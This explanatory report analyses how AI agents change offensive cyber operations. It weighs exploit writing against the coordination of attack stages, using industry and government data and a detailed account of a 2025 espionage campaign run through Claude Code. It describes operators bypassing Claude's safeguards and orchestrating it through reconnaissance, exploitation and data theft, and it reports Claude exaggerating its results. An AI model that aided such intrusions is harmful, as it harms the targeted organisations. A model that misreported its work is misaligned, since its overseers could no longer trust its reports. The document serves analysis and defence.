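# AI agents in offensive cyber operations: better exploit code or faster coordination of attacks

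## The stages of a cyberattack and the two claims about AI

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter or disrupt other people's computer systems without permission, usually to steal data, extort money, spy or do damage. Criminals and state agencies have carried out such attacks for decades with human operators and conventional software. Some now also use AI agents, language models that use tools and act over many steps towards a goal. An agent can help an attacker find a flaw in software and write code to exploit it, which makes the attack better. It can also do the routine work of an intrusion, often against many organisations at once, which makes attacks faster and more numerous. Specialists disagree about which effect adds more to the danger.

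### An ordinary ransomware intrusion

Attacks of any size proceed in an ordered sequence of stages, which security specialists call an attack chain or "kill chain". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a chain in which attackers identify targets and vulnerabilities, build and deploy their means of attack, and then keep their access until they have stolen the data or destroyed the systems they came for. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use.

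The criminal operation Medusa is a good example because US investigators have described it in detail and its methods work without AI. Medusa supplies ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for unlocking them. Its developers provide the software to other criminals, called affiliates, who use it in attacks. The operation had hit more than 500 organisations by April 2026, according to *#StopRansomware* (2025), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency (CISA), the FBI and the US health department (HHS) that was updated in August 2026.

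An intrusion starts with reconnaissance, which means finding targets and learning what systems they expose. Medusa's members usually look for any organisation running software with a known, unpatched vulnerability, rather than picking a company and studying it. Hospitals and other health providers are frequent victims.

The next stage is initial access, the first foothold in the victim's systems. Medusa typically gets it from access brokers, criminals who break into systems and sell or pass on the access. A broker may trick an employee into giving up a password, or may enter through software that the victim hasn't updated. Medusa recruits brokers on criminal forums and offers them between $100 and $1 million, and most of them seem willing to supply several ransomware operations at the same time. The trade-press item *CISA, FBI, Release Advisory on Gunra Ransomware* reports that Gunra, a younger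 group, offers its brokers a share of the ransom. The hand-off is the moment when one group passes its access to another. It allows a division of labour in which each group needs only the skills for its own part of the attack.

After the hand-off, the affiliate surveys the network, collects more passwords and uses them to reach other machines. Moving between machines in this way is called lateral movement, and the time between initial access and the first lateral movement is called the breakout time. Defenders care about breakout time because an intruder can usually harm only one machine before moving to others. Medusa's affiliates then copy valuable files to their own servers, encrypt the originals and delete backups that the victim might have used to restore them.

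The attackers then demand payment, threatening to keep the files locked and to publish the stolen data. CISA's *CSI StopRansomware Guide* calls this "double extortion" and adds that some criminals now skip the encryption and rely on the theft alone. Medusa demands contact within 48 hours, sets its price by the victim's published revenue and charges $10,000 for each extra day before publication. After one victim paid, a second Medusa member claimed that the negotiator had stolen the money and asked for half of the ransom again.

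### What held attackers back

An exploit is code, or a procedure, that turns a vulnerability into access or control. If attackers exploit a vulnerability before the software's maker has a fix, it is a zero-day. A vulnerability that has already been disclosed is an N-day, and it stays dangerous until organisations install the fix. The Medusa group uses newly announced exploits within 24 hours and has used some up to a week before the public learned of the vulnerability. Yet CISA, FBI and HHS found no indication that the group develops its own exploits. It gets them early from unknown sources or picks them up when they are published.

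*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) gives an economic explanation for why exploits have been scarce. Reverse-engineering a program, building an exploit and testing it cost roughly the same whether the program has a thousand users or a hundred million. Attackers therefore concentrated on widely used software, where the expected return justified the cost. Obscure products often had many flaws, but few people found it worthwhile to look for them.

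Skilled operators were also scarce. Someone has to make sense of an unfamiliar network, decide which machine to try next and recognise valuable data, and one person can attend to only a few networks at a time. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a review of malicious activity on the company's Claude models, identifies both the supply of working exploits and the supply of skilled operators who can deploy them as constraints.

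The dispute about AI is over which limit it loosens more. Medusa's record suggests that the shortage of people is the tighter limit, since a group can evidently claim 500 victims without writing any exploits. But Medusa attacks whoever is vulnerable to the exploits in circulation. An attacker who must get into one particular ministry or bank cannot choose targets that way, so the lack of a suitable exploit may be the tighter limit.

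### The exploit claim

On the first view, the large change is that AI can find and exploit flaws that few humans could. The essay *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* argues that language models are well suited to this work. A frontier model has already been trained on enormous amounts of source code and on the documented types of software bug. Finding a vulnerability mostly means matching code against those types and then searching for a way for an attacker to reach the flaw, and language models are good at both. An exploit also either works or fails, so an agent can test each attempt and try again without waiting for a human to judge the result.

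Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* described an experiment in January 2026 in which AI agents built more than 40 distinct exploits across six scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 solved four. Heelan concluded that people should start to assume a near future in which attackers are limited by "token throughput over time", meaning how much text they can afford to have models process, rather than by the number of hackers they employ. He applies this to breaking into networks and remaining there as well as to exploits, but the result he reports covers only exploits, so the wider forecast is an extrapolation.

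The claim gained force in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. If attackers gain that kind of ability, the fixed cost that protected obscure software disappears. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks* describes embedded devices, niche web services and other barely maintained components as a large group of targets that attackers previously had no economic reason to attack.

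### The coordination claim

The rival view emphasizes coordination, which means running and linking the stages of an attack, often against many targets at once. Anthropic agrees that AI-written exploits at scale are a danger, but considers the risk "more pronounced across the cyber kill chain", where attackers can work faster and on more targets with fewer resources. The company assesses uplift, or how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it, by speed, scale and depth.

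This evidence warrants caution because Anthropic sells the models in question and chose the cases for being notable. In addition, the attackers it caught in cyber operations between December 2025 and August 2026 were using its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and it found no malicious activity on the Mythos class. A ranking of dangers based on attackers who lacked the strongest exploit-writing models will naturally favour coordination. But Anthropic also reported evidence against its own emphasis, describing in the same document groups that kept Claude working on exploit research around the clock.

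Jiwon Lim, a former intern at the Washington think tank CSIS, makes a similar argument in *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, which CSIS published after the Mythos announcement. Lim argues that generative AI makes existing methods faster, cheaper and more accessible, and that defenders who fixate on AI-powered zero-days risk preparing for the wrong threat. Lim expects moderately skilled groups to gain most, because they know enough to check a model's output but have until now lacked the staff to operate at scale. In support, Lim cites industry figures showing that some 82 percent of intrusions detected in 2025 involved no malware, and that identity weaknesses such as stolen passwords contributed materially to almost 90 percent of the cases investigated by the security company Palo Alto Networks. An intruder with a valid password can log in without an exploit. However, the 82 percent figure does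 not show that those intrusions involved no exploits, since an attacker can use an exploit to get in and then install no malware.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of AI and the security of critical infrastructure, supports the claim about coordination. According to the survey, the new development is that AI can link stages of an attack that once needed closer human direction, though attackers still need access to the target, a way to validate the model's output, and judgement.

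Security companies mostly describe what they see in the same terms. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Is Making Attacks Cheaper, Faster and More Covert, Says ReliaQuest* reports that the company found attacks cheaper and quicker to scale but intrusion methods fundamentally unchanged. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* quotes Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, as saying in November 2026 that attackers were mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", only much faster and at greater scale. Both firms sell defences against fast attacks. PYMNTS's *AI Cyberattacks Leave Businesses Less Time to Respond* lists the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which does not sell such defences, alongside Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks among those reporting that agents probe familiar weaknesses and adapt when they meet resistance, sometimes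 within minutes.

Google's November findings also include a case that fits neither claim neatly, because AI supplied both the exploit and the labour. Google's researchers found a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to divide work, on an exposed server. The scaffold compared popular web applications before and after each security update, inferred what the update had repaired, wrote an exploit and launched it, with no human involved between these steps. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* relays Google's explanation that N-days suit language models well because the model can confine itself to the old and new code, the release notes and published research, whereas a search for zero-days has no such limits.

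### Why the two effects may multiply

A third group of researchers treats the choice between the claims as a false one. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a project of the research organisation SaferAI, build their models from four factors:

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack

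An intruder must get through every stage, so the probability of success is the product of the probabilities of passing each one. If an attack has five stages and the attacker passes each with probability 0.6, the whole attack succeeds about 8 times in 100. If AI makes success at one stage certain, that rises to about 13. If AI instead raises the probability at all five stages to 0.8, it rises to about 33, and an attacker who can also make three times as many attempts will have nearly thirteen times as many successes as before.

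The same arithmetic shows when one stage matters far more than the others. Against an organisation that installs every update promptly, the exploit stage might have a 0.05 chance of success and the other four stages 0.9 each. Perfecting those four would raise the overall chance of success by only about half, while raising the exploit stage to 0.5 would increase it tenfold. Against a careless organisation, the exploit stage is already nearly certain to succeed, so a better exploit adds almost nothing. Which claim is right therefore depends a good deal on the victim.

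The numbers these models produce are unreliable. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which uses the same stage-by-stage product, estimates a success rate for one type of attack of 0.084 when it multiplies the stages and 0.60 when it takes the rate from test evidence for a model at the level of Mythos Preview. The paper leaves this sevenfold gap as an open modelling question. The gap may arise because an agent that fails at a stage can often try again, which a simple product of estimates may not capture.

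Murray and colleagues found that AI available in 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of their nine scenarios. No single factor accounted for the increase, because AI helped with both "quantity" and "quality". Nine human experts supplied the estimates for one scenario, and language models simulating experts supplied most of the rest. The human experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chances of success. Some of that difference is inevitable because a probability cannot exceed one, but the experts still agreed least on the quantities that the coordination claim depends on. The team advises against using the exact figures for decisions.

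### Three meanings of "threat", and what would count as evidence

Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "a greater threat", which can refer to more victims, better-defended victims or worse damage to each victim. Murray and colleagues make a similar distinction between "volume uplift", an increase in the number of attacks, and "target uplift", the ability to attack larger, more valuable and better-defended organisations.

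Coordination's clearest effect is to increase the number of victims. Google's evidence suggests that it has so far helped less against strong defences. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that current attack frameworks give up stealth for speed and leave plenty of traces for defenders to find. A new zero-day, by contrast, can get an attacker into an organisation that has made no security mistakes. But exploits can also increase the number of victims, since one for a popular product can yield thousands in a week. Damage per victim depends on who the victim is and what the intruder does once inside. A single breach at a software supplier can expose hundreds of its customers, however the intruder got in.

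A rising share of intrusions that begin with zero-days would support the exploit claim, as would attacks on obscure software that attackers used to ignore and new exploits used by groups that previously lacked the skill to write them. NTN24 reports Google's counts of zero-days, which averaged 8 a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, with a jump to 22 in August. These counts don't show who or what found the flaws. Counts of published exploit code are even less reliable as evidence. After PHP's developers fixed two vulnerabilities in the programming language in October 2026, hundreds of purported exploits appeared, probably written by language models, and defenders had to work out which were real.

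If the coordination claim is right, attackers should still get in by ordinary methods, but with more victims per operator, shorter breakout times and quicker hand-offs. The best evidence would be a comparison of the same group before and after it adopted AI. A shorter time to exploit, the interval between a fix or disclosure and the first known exploitation, is consistent with both claims, because AI may have written the exploit or only helped someone use it on more targets sooner.

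No observer sees a whole attack. An AI company can read what an attacker asked its model to do but often cannot tell what happened on the victim's systems. Investigators called in after a breach can reconstruct how the intruder moved and how quickly, but they can rarely establish whether a person or an agent chose each step.

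## How fast intrusions moved between 2022 and 2026

Parts of an intrusion now take far less time than in 2022. The most detailed record is Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a yearly study by Google's incident-response company, whose staff spent more than 500,000 hours investigating attacks in 2025. CrowdStrike, which sells software for detecting intruders, measures breakout time. In autumn 2026 Microsoft (2026) wrote that AI was "compressing attack timelines", and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reached a similar conclusion. Each figure covers a different interval, so they are easy to confuse.

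| Interval | Reported figures | Measured by | Does the company credit AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access to hand-off (median) | More than 8 hours in 2022, 22 seconds in 2025 | Mandiant | No |
| Initial access to lateral movement (average) | 98 minutes in 2021, 29 minutes in 2025 | CrowdStrike | It reports growing use of AI, but the average does not isolate AI's effect |
| Initial access to detection (median) | 11 days in 2024, 14 days in 2025 | Mandiant | No |
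| Release of a fix to first known exploitation (mean) | About −7 days in 2025 | Mandiant (an estimate) | No |

Mandiant's data covers organisations that learned of a break-in and called for help, so it leaves out attacks that failed and attacks that nobody has noticed yet. Technology companies made up 17 percent of its cases in 2025 and financial firms almost 15 percent. Small businesses seldom hire investigators of this kind, so the figures are less informative about them.

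### The 22-second hand-off

Mandiant measures the hand-off interval from the access group's earliest activity on the victim's systems to the second group's earliest activity. The latter can be the arrival of that group's malware, which doesn't require anyone at a keyboard. In many cases the first group's malware delivered the second group's, so 22 seconds is roughly the time one program needs to fetch another.

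Access brokers used to break into a network, advertise the victim's country, industry and revenue on a criminal forum, and leave the access unused until somebody bought it. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), access groups now increasingly work directly with the group that will use the access, and install its malware, or its connection into the network, during the first infection. They have a customer before they break in, so they don't have to wait for a sale. Some ransomware groups advertise for such partners and typically offer them 20 to 50 percent of the profits. Others have standing partnerships, in which the hand-off generally takes less than 30 seconds.

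A human intruder can take many minutes to start work after a fast hand-off. In one of Mandiant's cases from 2025, an access group it calls UNC1543 passed its access to a network to UNC2165, a ransomware group that gets nearly all its access from UNC1543. The hand-off came about 70 minutes after the first infection, and someone from UNC2165 became active in the network 45 minutes later. The group then collected passwords, moved to other machines, stole terabytes of data, destroyed the backups and installed ransomware. Although the two groups were closely linked, the defenders had almost two hours to deal with the infection before a person took over.

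The eight hours saved are also a small part of a typical ransomware attack. When victims learned of the intrusion from the attackers, usually through a ransom note, a median of five days had passed since initial access, about 15 times as long.

The fall is so large partly because a median can jump when the mix of cases changes slightly. Suppose investigators time eleven hand-offs. Five are pre-arranged downloads that take 20 seconds and six are forum sales that take nine hours, so the median is nine hours. If one seller switches to a pre-arranged download, the median drops to 20 seconds, although neither method has become faster. Mandiant similarly suggests that the fall may reflect the spread of hand-offs that the second group commissions. The figure also covers only incidents with this division of labour, which made up 9 percent of those Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 4 percent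 in 2022.

Nothing in Mandiant's explanation requires AI. One malicious program can download another, and criminals can agree to share profits, without a language model. AI may have helped indirectly, since Mandiant found attackers using it to become more productive at reconnaissance, deceiving employees and writing malware. It also investigated a password-stealing program that used AI tools already installed on the victim's machine to search for files. But Mandiant attributes none of the fall to AI and does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI". It does not estimate how much AI shortened any stage, so any indirect contribution is unknown.

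The coordination claim predicts quicker hand-offs, but criminals sharply reduced hand-off times by changing whom they did business with. A short hand-off is therefore evidence of good coordination, but little evidence of whether people or AI agents did the coordinating.

### Breakout time

The average breakout time that CrowdStrike reports fell by about 70 percent in four years. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, reports that the fastest intruder took 27 seconds. It also calls CrowdStrike's 29-minute average a median, and the two can differ a lot when a few intrusions are very slow.

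Breakout time is more relevant to AI than the hand-off is. An intruder new to a network has to work out which machines are there and which passwords work on them, and an agent could do much of that work. According to AI CERTs, CrowdStrike also reported that criminals' AI-enabled operations rose 89 percent over the year. But that rise may have started from a very small number, and AI use rising while breakout times fell does not show that one caused the other.

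Other causes could also explain shorter breakout times. A criminal who arrives with an administrator's password can move to other machines almost at once, and so can one whose partner has already installed the necessary tools. Better defence may also lower the average by itself, because an intrusion has a breakout time only if the intruder moves beyond the first machine. When defenders evict slow intruders before that point, mainly the fast ones remain in the data.

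### Attackers who prefer to stay hidden

Mandiant's median dwell time, the time an intruder spends in a network before detection, rose from 11 to 14 days in 2025. It had fallen from 416 days in 2011 to 10 by 2023.

Mandiant attributes the rise mainly to spies and to North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false identities. Both groups went undetected for a median of 122 days. Staying longer lets spies keep reading the victim's files and fake employees keep drawing a salary. Intruders who used BRICKSTORM, a program that gives attackers hidden access, went undetected for an average of 393 days. Many organisations keep system logs for only 90 days, so when they discover such an intrusion they can no longer tell how it began.

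A change in the mix of cases may explain much of the increase. Espionage groups made up 16 percent of the attacking groups Mandiant encountered in 2025, twice their share in 2024, while financially motivated groups fell from 55 to 41 percent. The median time to detection could therefore rise without any group becoming stealthier. It also depends on who detects the intrusion. Organisations that found the intruder themselves did so after a median of 9 days, while those told by an outside party had been compromised for 25.

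Speed is of limited use to an intruder who plans to stay four months, and an agent that leaves many traces, as Google found current attack frameworks do, could give the intruder away. Spies may still gain from AI in reconnaissance, in finding a way in, or in sifting stolen documents, but none of that would shorten dwell time. Defenders who measure speed by dwell time could therefore miss AI's contribution to espionage entirely.

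### Exploits used before a fix exists

Exploits were the most common way in for the sixth year running, accounting for 32 percent of the 2025 investigations in which Mandiant could identify the route. Voice phishing, in which a caller tricks an employee into granting access, came next at 11 percent, followed by footholds that another group had already established (10 percent) and stolen passwords (9 percent). Exploits took the lead long before AI agents could write them, so their lead isn't evidence that attackers were using AI.

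The share of intrusions that began with an exploit varied widely by region, target and type of attack. Exploits were the initial means of access in 51 percent of cases in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but in only 6 percent of break-ins to cloud systems. In Asia and the Pacific, their share fell from 64 to 33 percent in one year. In ransomware cases, exploits ranked second at 27 percent, behind access obtained from another group, whose share doubled to 30 percent.

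*M-Trends 2026*, a Mandiant vice president's summary of the study, puts the mean time to exploit at an estimated −7 days (Kutscher, 2026). Time to exploit is the number of days from the release of a fix to the first known attack on the vulnerability, so an attack ten days before the fix counts as −10. The mean is negative because attackers' head starts on zero-days outweighed their delays in exploiting other vulnerabilities.

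The mean time from fix to first exploitation can be negative even when most of the exploited vulnerabilities are N-days. If attackers exploited one vulnerability 60 days before its fix and three others 5, 10 and 17 days after theirs, the mean would be −7 days. If they instead exploited each of those three within a day of its fix, the mean would fall to about −14, with no change in their use of zero-days. AI that only helped attackers turn published fixes into exploits could therefore push the mean further below zero. The mean also excludes vulnerabilities that nobody has exploited, and the recorded date of a first attack can move earlier when investigators find older traces.

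Kutscher concludes from the figure that exploitation is "routinely" occurring before a fix exists. The mean alone cannot establish this, but other evidence in the study supports his conclusion. The three vulnerabilities that Mandiant encountered most often, in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, were all zero-days. At least four groups probably exploited the SAP vulnerability before the company released a fix in April 2025, and six more exploited it afterwards. At least two groups used the Microsoft vulnerability before the fix and three more after it. A group linked to the CL0P extortion brand used the Oracle vulnerability to steal documents from many organisations, and the program it installed on their servers became the malware Mandiant saw most often that year.

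Mandiant does not connect these exploits with AI, and all of them predate Claude Mythos Preview. The 2025 data therefore show what capable groups can do with zero-days and provide a baseline for judging later years, but they cannot show whether AI will give more attackers access to such exploits.

Microsoft measures the time from a vulnerability's discovery "in the wild" to its weaponisation, when a working means of attack exists, whereas Mandiant measures from the fix to an actual attack, so the two measures don't form a single trend. Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) reports that Microsoft found its median had dropped to well below 24 hours. Clubic's *Microsoft prévient et alerte* (2026) says that another interval in the same Microsoft report, from disclosure to exploitation, usually lasts a few days.

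### What Microsoft attributes to AI

Microsoft's annual *Digital Defense Report*, dated 1 October 2026, covers July 2025 to June 2026 and gives AI a much larger role than Mandiant does. *Microsoft* (Coker, 2026), an article in Infosecurity Magazine, reports the company's claim that AI has helped attackers cut the time needed for data theft, the search for passwords and lateral movement from days to minutes. Adnkronos' *L'AI porta il cyberconflitto a velocità macchina* (2026) gives "a few seconds" for parts of the attack chain. Neither article gives the number of intrusions Microsoft timed or how long the same steps took in an earlier year. Without those figures, the claim is best treated as the judgement of well-placed observers who also sell AI-based defences.

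Among the intrusions that the company's incident responders investigated, the share that began with exploits against internet-facing applications rose from 15 to 24 percent in a year, and the share that began with phishing rose from 7 to 23 percent. Coker writes that AI is "likely" behind part of the rise in phishing, because it produces convincing personalised messages, and likely linked to the rise in exploits, because attackers use it to find vulnerabilities. Coker infers both links from what the tools can do rather than from measurements.

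The inference about phishing is the weaker of the two. Coker reports that the share of incidents that began with social engineering fell from 15 to 7 percent over the same period. Microsoft must count phishing separately, since phishing alone stood at 23 percent. Together, the two categories rose from 22 to 30 percent, a much smaller change than for phishing alone, so some of the increase in phishing may come from sorting cases differently. Mandiant saw email phishing fall from 14 to 6 percent between 2024 and 2025. The two companies have different clients, categories and reporting periods, so both may be right about their own cases. But Mandiant's figure would be hard to explain if AI-written messages were transforming phishing everywhere.

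The increase in exploits does not by itself support either claim about AI, but IT-Administrator's *Ungepatchte Schwachstellen* (2026) offers a clue. It reports that the intrusions Microsoft identified as AI-orchestrated all began at internet-facing services with known vulnerabilities. In those cases, AI saved labour but did not provide a new way in.

AI-orchestrated intrusions were still rare. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft saw them "at low volumes", and that most resembled an automated extortion attack that the security company Sysdig had documented in July 2026. In the majority of campaigns, humans still chose the targets, made the operational decisions and carried out the most complex intrusions. Microsoft expects that to change soon. According to Adnkronos, the company saw AI progress over six months from assisting attackers to directing parts of their operations. If AI-orchestrated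 intrusions were so few, they can hardly explain an acceleration across all attacks, and most of AI's effect on speed up to mid-2026 would have to come from humans who used it as an assistant.

### What the NCSC saw in autumn 2026

The NCSC is a government agency with no product to sell, and much of its evidence comes from organisations that report attacks to it. Between September 2025 and August 2026, it received 1,831 reports and judged 80 of the attacks nationally significant, according to *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by the technology trade association techUK. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026) reports that 88 percent of incidents at large organisations began with an exploit against a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or an exploit against a remote-access service.

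These counts do not separate attacks that involved AI from the rest. The agency still concludes that AI makes attacks easier, faster and cheaper, and its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reports that he expects the rise to come from vulnerabilities that organisations have tolerated for too long rather than from new methods of attack, because attackers can now find and exploit those vulnerabilities at far greater scale.

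A separate NCSC notice provides more direct evidence. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026) reports that the agency has seen a significant increase in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, just after the period of the annual review. Organisations in several sectors described attacks on internet-facing systems with agent software designed for security testing. Some services went down and some systems were breached. The agency found that the attackers used common tools and exploited no new vulnerabilities. The attacks stood out for their speed and persistence, which attackers achieved at low cost by using open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

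This is the clearest official support so far for the coordination claim, but the newspaper's account gives no number of incidents and no explanation of how the victims knew AI was involved. PYMNTS notes that attacks by agents can leave telltale bursts of activity. Conventional scanning software also produces bursts, so they are grounds for suspecting an agent but not proof of one.

The findings also differ from what the agency had emphasised a year earlier. In an assessment of AI's impact up to 2027, the NCSC expected the most significant development to be AI-assisted vulnerability research and exploit development. It also forecast that AI would almost certainly help attackers exploit known vulnerabilities and so increase the volume of attacks on systems without the latest fixes. The incidents since September closely match the second forecast. They do not refute the first, because fast and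 persistent attacks on exposed systems are the easiest for victims to notice. An attacker who used AI to find a zero-day and then worked quietly might still be inside the network, or appear in the records as an ordinary zero-day case.

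## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, a product that lets its Claude models write and run code with little supervision. Two months later it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), an account of a spying operation against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) reports that as many as four of the attempts succeeded, and that the attackers stole sensitive information in some of those cases.

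Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and has "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored it. Logan Graham, who heads the company's team for studying dangerous AI capabilities, explained why under oath at a December 2025 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). He cited the network the group used to hide its origin, targets that matched known Chinese interests, and operators who kept Chinese working hours, lunch breaks and national holidays. The working hours are weak evidence, since they fit anyone in the same time zone and an impostor could copy them. The network may be stronger evidence, but Anthropic has not published the details.

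China's foreign ministry said that Anthropic had made the accusation without evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Cisco AI researcher Tiffany Saade found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose an American product whose maker was likely to notice them, and suggested they may have wanted the publicity. The attackers' money and technical skill matter more than their nationality for judging what AI added.

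### What Claude did and what the operators decided

The attackers first built a scaffold that could divide an attack into technical tasks, assign them to several copies of Claude and track the results. They then chose the targets and bypassed Claude's safeguards. Claude played almost no part in this phase, the first of six that Anthropic describes.

In the second phase, Claude carried out reconnaissance against several targets at once, cataloguing hundreds of exposed services and looking for weaknesses. In one of the successful intrusions, it also mapped the internal network and identified the databases most worth attacking. The operators reviewed the findings and decided whether to proceed to an attack.

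In the third phase, Claude searched for a vulnerability, wrote an exploit and tested it. An operator reviewed the result and approved the attack, and Claude then used the exploit to get in. In Anthropic's example of this phase, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

Once inside, Claude collected passwords and other credentials, worked out which systems each one opened, and moved to other machines. The operators reviewed the stolen credentials and authorised their use, and separately approved access to especially sensitive systems.

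Claude had the most autonomy in the fifth phase, data theft. At one technology company, it searched the databases, identified proprietary information and sorted it by value to an intelligence service. In Anthropic's example from this phase, Claude worked for two to six hours, while the operator spent five to twenty minutes, mainly deciding which data to take.

The last phase was documentation, although Claude kept records throughout. These records let operators resume an attack after an interruption or take over from one another. Anthropic also found signs that the group passed its access to other teams once it had the intelligence it wanted. Mandiant's 22-second hand-offs are faster than anything Anthropic describes, but a criminal who receives access that way still has to learn the network. A written guide to the network would save the second team some of that work, but measuring hand-off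 time would not show this.

In its shorter post about the campaign, Anthropic estimates that humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions "per hacking campaign". If that means per target, taking all 30 targets through every phase would have required 120 to 180 decisions. At two to twenty minutes each, as in the two examples, one person could have made them in 4 to 60 hours. The actual number of decisions was probably lower, since most of the intrusions failed.

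### What the 80–90 percent counts

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the "tactical" work, meaning the hands-on steps of the attacks. It bases the estimate on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. At the operation's peak, the group sent Claude thousands of requests, often several per second, which is too fast for people to type. Anthropic's post at first gave the rate as thousands per second, and the company corrected it the next day. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote, which Anthropic considers a sign that it was analysing stolen material rather than explaining things to a human reader.

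This is good evidence that software issued most of the requests. It is not enough to calculate a percentage, and Anthropic has not shown how it calculated one. The company has also described the percentage in different ways. In the full report, the human share is 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security both that Claude automated 80 to 90 percent of the campaign's tasks and that it automated 80 to 90 percent of the work people previously had to do. These quantities can differ widely. If Claude runs 90 quick scans and a person makes ten difficult judgements, Claude has done 90 percent of the tasks but perhaps only half the work. Measured by time, Claude's share in the two examples would be about 95 percent.

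None of these versions seems to include the work of building the scaffold. Graham described the human share as reviewing Claude's output and directing the models, but Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people built the scaffold and that this was the hardest part of the operation. For 30 targets, building it may have been a large part of the total human work, though it could be a much smaller part for a group that reused the scaffold against hundreds.

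The estimate may also leave out work that the operators did outside Claude. Anthropic would have no record of an operator trying a stolen password by hand or asking a colleague whether a document was genuine. The company says that the operators had to validate all of Claude's claimed results carefully, and two to twenty minutes is not much time to validate several hours of work, so they may have done some of the checking outside Claude.

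Graham's preliminary estimate was that one operator with Claude did the work of a ten-person team. He used the 80 to 90 percent figure to illustrate this, so the two figures do not corroborate each other.

The group's working hours also suggest that people set more of the pace than the percentage implies. According to CyberScoop's account of the usage logs, the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seems to have done nothing during a Chinese holiday. Michael Coates, an investor in security start-ups who testified beside Graham, warned that agents let attackers operate without stopping to sleep. This group seems to have made little use of that ability, perhaps because its agents soon needed approval to continue.

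### Ordinary tools, linked together

The case is cited as evidence for the coordination claim mainly because the tools were ordinary. The group relied on free, publicly available software for security testing, such as network scanners and password crackers, and Anthropic found little custom malware. Most of the custom programming connected Claude to these tools. Graham testified that the campaign produced no fundamentally new attack techniques. Coates agreed that the methods may not have been novel, but called the orchestration and automation "a meaningful shift in adversary capability".

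In an ordinary intrusion, a person reads the output of one tool, decides what it means and chooses the next tool. In this campaign, Claude did much of the interpretation. It also kept a separate record of each target for days at a time, so an operator could leave one network, work on another and return without reconstructing what had happened. This lets one person handle more networks.

The coordination was new even for 2025. Klein told CyberScoop that in March 2025 attackers were still copying text from chatbot conversations to build malware and deceptive emails. After the release of Claude Code, they used it to write scripts faster. In a case Anthropic reported that summer, attackers used Claude during intrusions but directed the operations themselves. These were different attackers with different aims, so the sequence shows what the most advanced users were doing at each point rather than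 how much any one group gained.

Claude also found a vulnerability in a target's systems and wrote a custom exploit for it, which saved the operators skilled work. But the vulnerability was of a familiar type, and Anthropic does not claim that it was a zero-day in widely used software. The company also does not say how many of the successful intrusions depended on an exploit that Claude had written, or whether a published one would have worked as well. The case therefore supports the claim that AI makes routine exploits easier to write, but not the stronger claim that it finds ways in that few people could find.

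### False results

Claude often overstated what it had achieved. Anthropic found that Claude reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that Claude sometimes falsely claimed to have entered an internal system, and that the operators had to review its work because of such exaggeration.

Language models make the same kind of error, usually called hallucination, in ordinary office work. In an attack chain the errors can accumulate, because each stage builds on the results of the previous one. If a model's reports are accurate nine times out of ten, the chance that five in a row are accurate is 59 percent. An operator who checks the results between stages can stop an error from spreading, but each check delays the attack.

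Some false results are easy to catch. A password either works or fails, so the scaffold can make the agent try it before the attack continues. An exploit can be tested in much the same way. Better software might remove many errors of this kind. Judging whether a document is secret or valuable is harder to automate, because no simple test gives the answer. False results may therefore hold back the later stages of an attack, which require more interpretation, for longer than they hold back the break-in.

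Anthropic has not published an error rate or said how many hours the checking took. Graham said only that it limited the operation's overall effectiveness. Toby Murray (2025) suggests in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that hallucination may explain why so few of the intrusions succeeded. That is plausible, but large companies and government agencies are hard to breach, and a human team might have failed against most of them too. Anthropic's bans may also have cut some attempts short.

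In November 2025, Anthropic considered false results an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. That judgement applied to the models of the time, and the company released much stronger ones in 2026.

### Doubts about the account

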